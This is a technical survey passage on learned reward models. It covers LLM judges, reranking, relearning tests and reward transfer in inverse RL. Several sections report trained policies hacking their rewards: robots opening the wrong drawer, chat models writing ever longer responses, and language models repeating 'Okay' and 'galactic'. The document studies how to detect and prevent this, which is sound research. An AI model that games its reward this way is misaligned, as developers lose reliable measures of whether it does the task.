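Language-model judges can be poor substitutes for people on tasks with no agreed criteria. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared how language-model judges and human panels ranked models on creative marketing. The rank correlation between judges and people was typically 0.35 or less, and changing the judge often changed the order of the models.

Trained reward models are somewhat better than judges at reranking. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), 88.3% of the solutions that a 70-billion-parameter judge chose for the GSM8K maths problems were correct, compared with 88.8% and 90.0% for two trained reward models with 8 billion parameters. Random choice gave 82.1%, and majority voting beat all of them with 90.8%.

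#### Cost

The price of a prompted judge hardly matters when comparing two policies. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) estimated that judging datasets of 56,000 to 233,000 items with GPT-4o would cost $133 to $300, or about $1.30 to $3.10 per thousand items. A test on 1,000 prompts would cost a few dollars. But a service that reranks 16 answers for each of a million prompts a day would pay roughly $21,000 to $49,000 a day at those prices. The obvious choice for such a service is a small reward model that reads each answer once and returns a number without writing any reasoning.

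RL also needs a very large number of scores. Lai and colleagues used Gemini-3-Pro to evaluate reasons on their benchmarks, but found it too expensive for training and used an open model there instead. For the same reason, Chi and colleagues replaced their computer-using agent with random clicks during RL, which meant they had to leave out games.

#### Bias

A prompted judge that sees two answers side by side may favour the one in a particular position. An ordinary reward model cannot have this bias because it scores each answer separately. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, putting the worse answer first reversed 9.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices and 45.8% of Qwen3-8B's. Running each comparison in both orders corrects much of this but takes twice as many judge calls.

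On the nine biases that apply to both judges and reward models, the best of each were fairly close. The changes reversed 8.5% of correct choices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.4% for the two best reward models. The rate was 20% to 27% for the other five reward models. Training a model to write judgements did not help by itself, since the four judges trained this way reversed 24% to 42% of their correct choices across all the biases tested.

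A judge may also favour answers from its own model family, which matters when a company compares its policy with a competitor's. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats this as overconfidence about one group of answers. It adjusts the judge's stated probabilities afterwards to match how often people prefer the answers in each group. This correction needs human preference data, as does training a reward model.

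The two approaches are also merging. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a judge, rewarding it only when its choice was correct and its reasons matched the reference. Training raised the judge's accuracy on pairs from RewardBench 2 from 87.9% to 92.0%, equal to Gemini-3-Pro's. An 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 53.9 on eight outside tests before RL, 59.1 after RL with the original Qwen3-14B as judge, and 61.7 after RL with the trained judge.

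## Training a new policy on an existing reward

Developers often judge a learned reward by how well the policy they trained with it performs. This is weak evidence, because annotators corrected the reward only on behavior that policy produced.

When people compare clips of a policy's behaviour during training, as in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), they soon see any trick it uses to score highly without doing the task, and the next update of the reward model lowers the score for that behaviour. But errors remain in situations that the policy never visits, and a new policy may encounter them because it starts with different behaviour.

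### Relearning

Relearning tests for such errors directly. The developer freezes the reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch and measures how well that policy does the real task.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran this test on nine Atari games. They first trained reward models and agents together, using up to 6,800 comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program with access to the game score replaced the human annotator. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a fixed reward should be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply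 while the score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward. The team saw persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied what makes relearning fail. In one environment, HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner), they used a fixed 2,000 comparisons, labelled according to the true reward. They varied how much the original policy trained between rounds of labelling, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

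When the original policy practised more, it performed better, but new policies trained on the resulting reward model performed worse. The team's explanation is that a policy with more practice is already good in most rounds of labelling, so nearly all the compared clips show fast running, whereas with little practice they range from stumbling to running. A new policy begins by stumbling, and a reward model trained on few such clips gives it no useful signal for improving. If this is right, developers who want to reuse a reward should keep labelling clumsy behaviour even after their own policy no longer shows it.

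The effect did not appear in a 10 by 10 grid, where new policies performed about equally well no matter how long the original policy had trained. The learned rewards moved further from the true reward in EPIC distance after 400,000 steps, but this did not harm relearning.

In a larger grid, the new policies' performance depended on the design of the reward model. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into an inside half, where the agent earns reward, and an outside half. The original policy mostly stays inside, so the comparisons contain little information about the outside, and a neural network may give some outside cells very high scores by accident. McKinney and colleagues computed the best policy for each frozen reward, apart from a little randomness, so poor RL training could not cause a failure. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original, but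 almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about the same in both cases, so this difference could not be seen from their results.

Averaging helps because accidental errors partly cancel. Suppose each network's errors on 200 unvisited cells are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the 200 errors is about 2.7 on average. For the mean of five networks, it is about 1.2, which is less likely to exceed the true reward available in the visited cells.

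These environments are simple, and the team tested the ensemble only in the grid. But the results support the team's view that a method that produces a good policy and an unusable reward has learned a policy from preferences, using the reward as a training aid. Such a method is fine for someone who needs only that policy.

### Why a small prediction error can cause a large loss

A reward model can predict well on its own data and still be a bad training target. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret. This is because prediction error is averaged over the training data, and the new policy may produce behaviour that is rare in that data.

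Suppose one training example in 10,000 shows a behaviour with a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 1. All other scores are exact, and the highest is 0.9. The root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but a policy that maximises the learned reward always chooses the overrated behaviour, so it earns 0 instead of 0.9. Making the behaviour rarer in the data can bring the measured error arbitrarily close to 0 without reducing the 0.9 in lost reward.

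Let $e$ be the error of the learned reward, $d$ the distribution of the training data and $\pi$ the distribution of the new policy's behaviour. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e| = \mathbb{E}_d\!\left[\frac{\pi}{d}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C}\;\varepsilon, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_d\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{d}\Big)^2\right], \quad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_d[e^2]}$$

In the example, $C$ is 10,000, so the bound on the average error is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The reward model overrates the new policy by exactly this amount. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound for language models using the same two quantities, the error on the training data and the distance of the policy from those data.

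A KL penalty limits $C$ if the training data came from the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, no behaviour can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as probable as it was under that policy. For $\beta = 0.2$ this factor is 148, so the overrated behaviour in the example could rise to at most 1.5%. For $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is nearly 500 million, so the bound offers no protection. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore treats reward learning as a prediction problem that gives more weight to errors on behaviour the optimised policy will produce.

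This also suggests where to collect accurate labels. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers correcting a surrogate reward with some true scores. It proves that regret depends on how well the corrected reward fits the true one on the scored outputs, and on how well those outputs cover the policies between the trained policy and the ideal one. Outputs from the initial policy alone may cover those policies badly.

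### CriticHack: more successes and more wrong drawers

A KL penalty offers little protection against errors about common behaviour. Luo and colleagues found such an error in two reward models for robots. In their main task, a robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a *wrong-object failure* if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.

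The team took a policy trained on demonstrations and trained it further in simulation, with 5,040 attempts per run. The reward was the success probability that a frozen Robometer gave at the end of each attempt's video. Control runs instead used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The team tested each policy on 512 fixed random seeds. The initial policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time.

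| Reward used in training | Change in success, points | Change in wrong-object failures, points |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, on re-rendered video | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so the two small increases in the last column could be due to chance. All five Robometer runs increased both outcomes. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen a 10-point gain and concluded that the reward was working.

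Robometer's published recipe, which adds rewards for progress, ends an attempt once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of the successes.

The problem also appeared on a physical robot. The simulation-trained policies ran on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials for each reward and 120 for the initial policy. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer and were 10.0% after training on the completion signal. Each of the three Robometer runs had at least 9 wrong-object failures in 40 trials, while no completion-signal run had more than 5. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the completion signal.

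#### Why Robometer looked accurate

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall but 0.539, hardly better than guessing, when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

The overall AUROC is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind. Of the 424 failures, 352 were attempts in which the arm opened neither drawer far enough, and the AUROC against these was 0.914. The other 72 were wrong-object failures, with an AUROC of 0.539, so the average is 0.83 × 0.914 + 0.17 × 0.539 = 0.850. It would still have been 0.844 if Robometer had separated wrong-object failures from successes no better than chance.

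To find the cause, the team rescored stored videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to nearly zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than attempts that opened the top one. Robometer's scores therefore depend on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names.

#### Why both outcomes increased

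The closed-form solution for training with a KL penalty explains the result. It multiplies each attempt's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales the probabilities. In an illustrative case with $\beta = 0.2$, every success scores 0.6, every wrong-object failure 0.55 and every other failure 0.2.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
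| Success | 17.2% | 0.60 | 20.1 | 46% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.55 | 15.6 | 29% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 2.7 | 25% |

Wrong-object failures double even though they score lower than successes, because both outcomes take probability from the much larger group of low-scoring failures. Under light optimisation, the share $p(c)$ of an outcome $c$ changes according to

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

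so an outcome becomes more frequent if its average score exceeds the average over all attempts. The overall average in the illustration is 0.32. Robometer's actual averages were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall.

Under strong optimisation, the highest individual scores matter more than the averages. In a simpler form of training, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise inputs, and in one run it concentrated on the inputs with the highest scores. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. This is the familiar kind of overoptimisation, which a developer would notice.

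#### A prediction made before training

Because it is easy to trust an explanation found after the fact too much, the team tested theirs on a new task. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube of nearly the same red as a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so it could stack the decoy instead of the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for stacking the target and stacking the decoy.

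Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. The team predicted that training would increase wrong stacks if the decoy was in that position, but not if the cubes swapped places. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% with the decoy in the favoured position, and reduced them from 18% to zero with the cubes swapped. A third prediction, for training with both a near-red and a blue decoy, was also correct.

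The same reasoning gives a check that a developer can run before training:

1. Run the initial policy on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, and in seven of them the team made the prediction before training. It needs labels for 120 to 512 attempts, far fewer than the 5,040 attempts of one training run. Its main weakness is that someone has to think of the failure first. A developer who never considered the upper drawer would have put both kinds of failure in the same group.

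#### Repairing the reward

The team's repair removes the credit for moving objects that the instruction doesn't mention. After each attempt, the simulator puts those objects back where they started and re-renders the video frames. The same frozen Robometer then scores the new frames. The average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Training on the repaired reward raised success about as much as the completion signal did, without a clear increase in wrong-object failures. In the stacking task, it eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

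Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than 1 mm, did not help either. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot nudged another drawer at least that far, and training with this rule reduced the number of successes to 25. The repair requires a simulator during training, and it would need changes for tasks in which the robot must first move something out of the way.

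Another solution is to collect labels. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled attempts, many of them by policies already trained on learned rewards. When they started from a different initial policy, training on Robometer alone raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures, and the classifier alone did equally well. The classifier stayed frozen while the policy trained, so a frozen reward can be enough if its training data include the behaviour that optimisation produces.

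### PARED: refitting the reward during training

Instead of anticipating where the policy will go, a developer can refit the reward as it moves. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, do this with a method called Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED). Like GAIL, PARED trains a discriminator to tell demonstrations from the policy's own outputs. But the discriminator sees only eight numbers for each response:

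- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter language model;
- the proportions of five topics in the text;
- the length in tokens.

A logistic formula combines these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products into a probability $D$ that the response is a demonstration, and the reward is $\log D$. Anyone can read the formula's weights to see what the reward favours.

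The demonstrations were 4,000 GPT-5.1 responses, half written for adults and half for children. Each audience has its own discriminator, and a single policy serves both. The method needs no human preferences beyond those already built into the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

#### Reranking with PARED

Wiliński and colleagues first used the reward without training a policy. On new prompts, the discriminators distinguished GPT-5.1's demonstrations from responses by a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. The team then used the reward to choose the best of 16 responses by GPT-OSS-20B, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare it with a random one of the other 15. The chosen response won 54.1% of the decided comparisons for adults and 62.7% for children. The result for adults could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval starts at 48.8%.

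The discriminator had learned to tell two sources apart, but reranking requires telling good responses from bad ones within one source. In a control experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, with and without the instructions used for the demonstrations. The AUC was only 0.676, so much of the original accuracy probably came from differences between the two models. The 16 candidates were also very similar, so reranking had little room to improve the results.

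#### Training with PARED

The team next trained two small chat models with the reward and kept refitting the discriminators on recent responses throughout training. In the table, 50% means the judge found the trained model no better than the original chat model.

| Training | Win rate, Qwen2.5-3B | Win rate, Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 79.0% | 50.1% |
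| PARED from the original model | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL on the two quality scores | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

PARED improved both fine-tuned models, although it reused the same demonstrations. For Qwen, it was the best method tested. For Gemma, averaging the helpfulness and harmlessness scores worked much better than learning how to combine them. A single language model judged all the responses, so some of the gains may reflect its bias toward certain styles or lengths.

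After fine-tuning, Qwen's responses were already very similar to the demonstrations on the eight features. PARED training made them less similar but raised their win rate, so the gains also don't come simply from matching the demonstrations more closely.

#### Frozen and refitted discriminators

To isolate the effect of refitting, the team repeated the Qwen training with discriminators that were fitted once and then frozen, with and without response length as a feature.

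| Features | Starting point | Win rate, frozen reward | Win rate, refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, with length | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Eight, with length | Fine-tuned model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | Fine-tuned model | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The 58.1% result is worse than the fine-tuned model's 79.0% before any RL. The frozen reward's weights show that the problem was rewarding longer responses. For adults, the weight on length (in units of 2,048 tokens) was +2.57 and the weight on its square was +2.75. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens therefore multiplies the odds that a response counts as a demonstration by about eleven, ignoring interactions with other features.

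During training, the policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator's AUC fell to 0.076, so the policy's responses scored higher than the demonstrations 92% of the time. With the discriminator refitted, the average length reached only 648 tokens and the AUC stayed near 0.54, because length stopped indicating a demonstration once long responses came mostly from the policy.

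This is strong evidence for refitting, but the last two rows of the table qualify it. Without length as a feature, the frozen reward did almost as well as the refitted one. For the original model, removing length from the frozen reward raised the win rate by 16 points, while refitting raised it by 5. The team evaluated the versions with and without length separately, so comparisons between them are approximate. Refitting corrected a fault that a developer could have removed in advance by reading the weights. That is possible only because the reward has eight named inputs, whereas nobody can find and delete the length feature in a reward model with billions of parameters.

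The starting policy mattered too, since the same kind of frozen reward did not cause similar growth in length when training began from the original model. A frozen reward that works for one policy may therefore fail for another, even on the same prompts.

### Whether to freeze or refit

Neither keeping the reward model fixed nor refitting it is safe by default. The case for refitting is strongest when people or another trusted source label the new policy's behaviour, as in the Atari experiments. Refitting can also help without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly retrains the reward model on its original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce. This significantly improved summaries and chat responses. The method needs the probability that the original policy gave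 each response, so it does not work with comparisons from unknown sources.

Refitting a reward model helps only if the new data is good. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes environments in which the observed reward includes a bonus for cheating. A reward model that kept learning from those observations would learn the bonus too, so freezing it is safer. The frozen reward was good enough where it already matched the true reward, but the policy exploited its errors elsewhere. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they settle into a form of hacking that is harder to detect.

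Retraining the reward model on known faults may not be enough either. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model on frozen reward models for counselling and creative writing. The rewards kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Retraining the reward model on the bad habits the team had identified did not prevent hacking, probably because retraining removes only the faults someone has found, and the policy can then learn to exploit others.

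Dynalize keeps the reward model frozen and instead updates a list of penalties. Every five training steps, a language model reads a sample of the policy's responses and may add a description of a bad habit that the reward seems to encourage. A second model checks every response against the list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. The final counselling score was 3.80, compared with 3.37 with the reward model alone, and the final writing score was 60.5, compared with 54.8. The reward model remains available for other uses, and the penalties are short texts that a developer can read, edit and apply to another policy.

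Refitting also ties a reward to its policy. PARED's final discriminators barely distinguished the policy's responses from the demonstrations, so, like GAIL's, they may be of little use for ranking that policy's samples. PARED limits this problem by giving the initial data half the weight in each refit, but Wiliński and colleagues did not train a new policy on the final reward.

The labels may be easier to reuse than the reward model. Comparisons from early, middle and late training cover a wide range of behaviour, including every trick that annotators caught. A developer can fit a new reward model to all of them, freeze it, and test it by training a policy on it from scratch before relying on it. If the new policy starts to exploit this reward, the developer can collect labels of its behaviour and add them to the dataset. This takes more work than downloading a finished reward model, and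 it is possible only if the original developers kept their data.

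## Transfer to environments with changed dynamics

A new policy may also have to work in a new environment, where even a reward that was faultless in the old one can fail. The classical argument for IRL is that a reward should transfer to such an environment better than a policy. A policy specifies actions, and an action that used to lead to the goal may now lead into a wall. A reward that describes the goal is still correct, so it can be used to train a new policy to get there another way. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) formalize this property in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calling a learned reward *disentangled* for a set of dynamics if, under each of them, it has the same optimal policy as the true reward.

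The argument holds only if the task stays the same and the developer can train in the new environment, either directly or in a simulator. The learned reward must not encode the old dynamics, unlike the stored scores in the exchanged-actions example. It must also give useful scores in situations that the demonstrations never reached, because a new policy may encounter many of them.

### AIRL: separating the reward from the dynamics

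Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), tries to keep the old dynamics out of the reward. It trains a discriminator and a policy in turn, as GAIL does, but gives the discriminator a special form:

$$D = \frac{1}{1 + \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-f}}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The current policy supplies $\pi(a\mid s)$, so the discriminator learns only $g$ and $h$. The function $g$ depends on the current state alone, and the developer keeps it as the reward. The two terms with $h$ have the form of potential-based shaping. During training they can absorb information about where actions lead, and the developer discards them afterwards.

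Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ can recover the true reward. The proof has five steps:

1. When the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so $f$ equals the log-probability of the expert's action, which is the expert's advantage.
2. If the true reward $r$ depends only on the state and every action has a single possible result, this advantage is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$.
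3. Setting $f$ equal to the advantage and writing $u = h - V$ gives $g(s) - r(s) - u(s) = -\gamma u(s')$.
4. The left side depends only on $s$, so $u$ has the same value at every state that can follow $s$.
5. If chains of such shared predecessors connect all the states, $u$ is the same number $c$ everywhere. Then $h(s) = V(s) + c$ and $g(s) = r(s) + (1-\gamma)c$.

The constant is harmless unless the agent can influence when an episode ends.

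The condition in step 5 can fail even in simple environments. Suppose an agent on a chessboard has to move one square up, down, left or right at every step. It always alternates between black and white squares, so no chain connects the two colours. The learned reward may then include a bonus of 1 on black squares and a penalty of $\gamma$ on white ones. This changes nothing during training, because the agent has to alternate. But in a new environment where the agent can stand still, it may stay on a black square forever to collect the bonus. Allowing it to stand still in the training environment would have prevented this.

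Fu and colleagues also proved a converse, that a reward can be disentangled for all possible dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. This rules out tasks whose true reward depends on the action, for example because movement uses energy. The restriction can also lower performance even when the dynamics are the same in training and testing. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 when the reward could depend on the action and 892 when it couldn't, compared with 1,811 for the expert. The difference was much smaller on the three other tasks.

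#### The changed maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer in two simulations. In the first, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze by going around the left side of a wall during training and the right side in the test environment. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learns to run, and its two front legs are shrunken and disabled in the test environment. They trained new policies in each test environment using the learned rewards. GAN-GCL is an older adversarial method whose discriminator judges whole trajectories.

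| What transfers | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, no further training | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward worked almost as well as the true reward. When the reward also took the action as an input, it encouraged the old route, which was now blocked, and did no better than the policy GAIL had learned in the original maze. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl forward on its hind legs, which it did not learn with any other learned reward, but its return was only 41% of what it achieved when trained on the true reward.

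The comparison with GAIL is somewhat unfair because GAIL's policy was not trained in the new environment. However, the extra training alone does not explain AIRL's success, since policies trained there on the other learned rewards failed.

Gui and Doshi (2025) are more critical of AIRL in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*. They object that its claims about transfer have no theoretical guarantee. This goes too far, since the recovery theorem is a guarantee, and Gui and Doshi use the same theory to justify their own method. But the theorem assumes perfect training, which no real run achieves. They also object that AIRL's rewards are too closely tied to the expert's trajectories to train a policy from scratch. This objection has more support, since Fu and colleagues themselves note that rewards from the end of training are hard to optimise from scratch.

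### BC-IRL: a reward that guides from anywhere

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute poor transfer to the objective that AIRL and related methods optimise. A reward that only has to separate the expert's behaviour from other behaviour can be high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. In a simple task where a point moves to the centre of a plane, four demonstrations produced an X-shaped reward. A new policy that starts between the arms of the X gets no indication of which way to go.

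BC-IRL instead judges a reward by what a policy learns from it:

1. Run the current policy, score the states it visits and improve the policy by one gradient step on those scores.
2. Measure the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's actions in the demonstrated states.
3. Differentiate this error through the policy update to find out how a different reward would have brought the policy closer to the expert, and adjust the reward accordingly.

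A gradient step first updates the policy parameters $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta + \alpha\nabla_\theta J_\psi(\theta)$, where $J_\psi$ is expected return under a reward with parameters $\psi$. The reward parameters are then updated to reduce the squared error between the new policy's actions and the demonstrated ones, $\mathbb{E}[(\pi_{\theta'}(s) - a)^2]$. Because the policy explores during training, the reward must also guide it usefully away from the demonstrated paths. The method requires an RL algorithm that uses the reward directly in its policy update, which excludes popular algorithms that improve the policy through a learned value function.

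On the plane, BC-IRL learned a reward that rises towards the centre from every direction. Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting points that the demonstrations did not cover. Their final squared distance from the goal averaged 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's, although AIRL's results varied widely between its three runs. With three times as much training, AIRL's policy also came close to the goal, at 0.08. AIRL's X-shaped reward therefore had its maximum in nearly the right place but made learning slow.

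The larger test used a simulated robot arm that had to bring its gripper within 10 cm of a target. The 100 demonstrations had targets in a cube 0.2 m wide, and the tests used wider cubes. The table shows success rates.

| Width of test cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | Old BC-IRL policy | Old AIRL policy | Old GAIL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% | 88% |
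| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% | 58% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% | 37% |

On the two smaller cubes, transferring the reward worked better than transferring the policy for both methods, which supports the classical claim. On the largest cube, AIRL's reward did slightly worse than its old policy, probably because the reward gave poor guidance far from the demonstrations. Action-dependent scores can't explain this failure, because AIRL's reward depends only on the state.

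These tests changed starting positions and goals but not the dynamics, so they don't show whether BC-IRL's rewards would still work if the agent had a broken leg or a wall were moved.

### Learned intrinsic rewards and different kinds of learner

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, also learn a reward by differentiating through policy updates, but without demonstrations. They train agents on this *intrinsic reward*, which can differ from the task's reward. They adjust it over the lifetimes of many agents, each lasting many episodes, so that agents that learn from it collect as much of the task's reward as possible. The intrinsic reward can depend on an agent's whole history, so it can encourage exploration early in life and, later, repetition of what worked.

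In small proof-of-concept environments, the learned reward remained useful when the team changed the dynamics or used it to train a different kind of agent. For example, a reward learned with agents that adjust a policy directly could also train agents that learn the values of actions. Methods that transfer a policy did not generalise in this way. The team's explanation is that a reward captures what an agent should strive for, while a policy captures how to behave.

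This is good evidence for reuse in training, but such a reward would be a poor choice for comparing finished policies, because the same behaviour can receive different scores depending on what the agent did earlier in its lifetime. Learning the reward also requires access to the task's own reward, which most applications of IRL lack.

### Rewards over abstracted states

Making the reward depend only on the state does not help if the state looks different in the new environment. An ant with two disabled legs has unusual joint angles even when it runs well, and a reward fitted to those angles may penalise an ant with different disabilities. The movement of the torso is more similar between the two ants.

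Gui and Doshi's method, TraIRL, looks for such common features. It takes demonstrations from at least two source environments and trains several networks together:

- a shared *encoder*, which compresses each state into a short list of numbers, the abstracted state;
- a separate *decoder* for each source, which reconstructs the original state from the abstracted one;
- a discriminator, which separates the expert's abstracted states from those of the policies in training;
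- a small reward network, which learns to vary with the discriminator's output.

A new policy then trains in the target environment, with rewards computed from its encoded states. Perturbing the inputs one at a time showed that the ant's abstracted state was most sensitive to the torso's forward speed, as one would hope.

Gui and Doshi compared TraIRL with three other methods for imitation under varying dynamics, of which I2L was the strongest. The table gives average returns in the target environments.

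| Sources | Target | TraIRL | I2L | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, rear or front leg disabled | No disability | 5,835 | 4,513 | 6,420 |
| Ant, legs 1 and 2 or 0 and 3 disabled | Legs 1 and 3 disabled | 2,918 | 2,585 | 3,369 |
| Ant, legs 1 and 2 or 0 and 3 disabled | Legs 0 and 2 disabled | 3,157 | 2,618 | 3,591 |

Learning the reward from several source environments was important. A reward learned only from HalfCheetah with a disabled rear leg led to a score of 4,867 in that environment, but 533 with the front leg disabled and 3,159 with neither leg disabled.

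However, TraIRL's lead on HalfCheetah depends on a setting that limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change, and a developer could not choose its value from the sources alone. Lowering it from the standard 10 to 1 raised returns in the sources from 4,404 and 4,359 to 4,646 and 4,602, but cut the return in the target from 5,835 to 3,228. The team tried six alternatives to its standard settings, and none earned more than 4,548 in the target, about the same as I2L. The other methods ran with their default settings, so the comparison probably overstates TraIRL's advantage.

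TraIRL also fails when the sources lack information that matters in the target. In one test, leg 0 was disabled in both sources and was the only working leg in the target. TraIRL's return was 152, compared with the expert's 1,655, and the other three methods had returns between 131 and 169. Adapting the encoder to a single demonstration from the target raised TraIRL's return to 1,397.

### Why several dynamics narrow the possible rewards

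Demonstrations from several environments can also help without any learned abstraction, because they rule out rewards that fit only one of them. In the exchanged-actions example, action *a* leads from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and action *b* leads to $s_2$. Let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be the unknown rewards of the two actions, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the unknown rewards for ending the episode from $s_1$ and $s_2$. For an expert with the usual bonus for randomness, the frequency of each choice reveals the difference between the two totals. With true totals of 1 and 0.9, the expert picks *a* 52.5% of the time, which gives

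$$(x_a + y_1) - (x_b + y_2) = 0.1$$

Many rewards satisfy this equation, including the misleading table with $x_a = 5$, $x_b = 0$, $y_1 = -4$ and $y_2 = 0.9$. After the actions exchange effects, the expert picks *b* 52.5% of the time, which gives a second equation:

$$(x_b + y_1) - (x_a + y_2) = 0.1$$

Adding the equations gives $y_1 - y_2 = 0.1$, and subtracting them gives $x_a = x_b$. Together they rule out the misleading table, because it predicts a difference of −9.9 in the second environment. The overall level of the rewards at each step is still unknown, but no choice in either environment depends on it.

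Expert demonstrations in one environment generally leave one free number per state, the shaping potential. A reward that fits demonstrations from two environments must satisfy both sets of constraints, with one set of potentials under the first dynamics and another under the second. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) cites earlier proofs that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant if their dynamics differ sufficiently. If the second environment is too similar to the first, it repeats the same information, however many demonstrations the expert gives there.

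### Choosing where the expert should demonstrate

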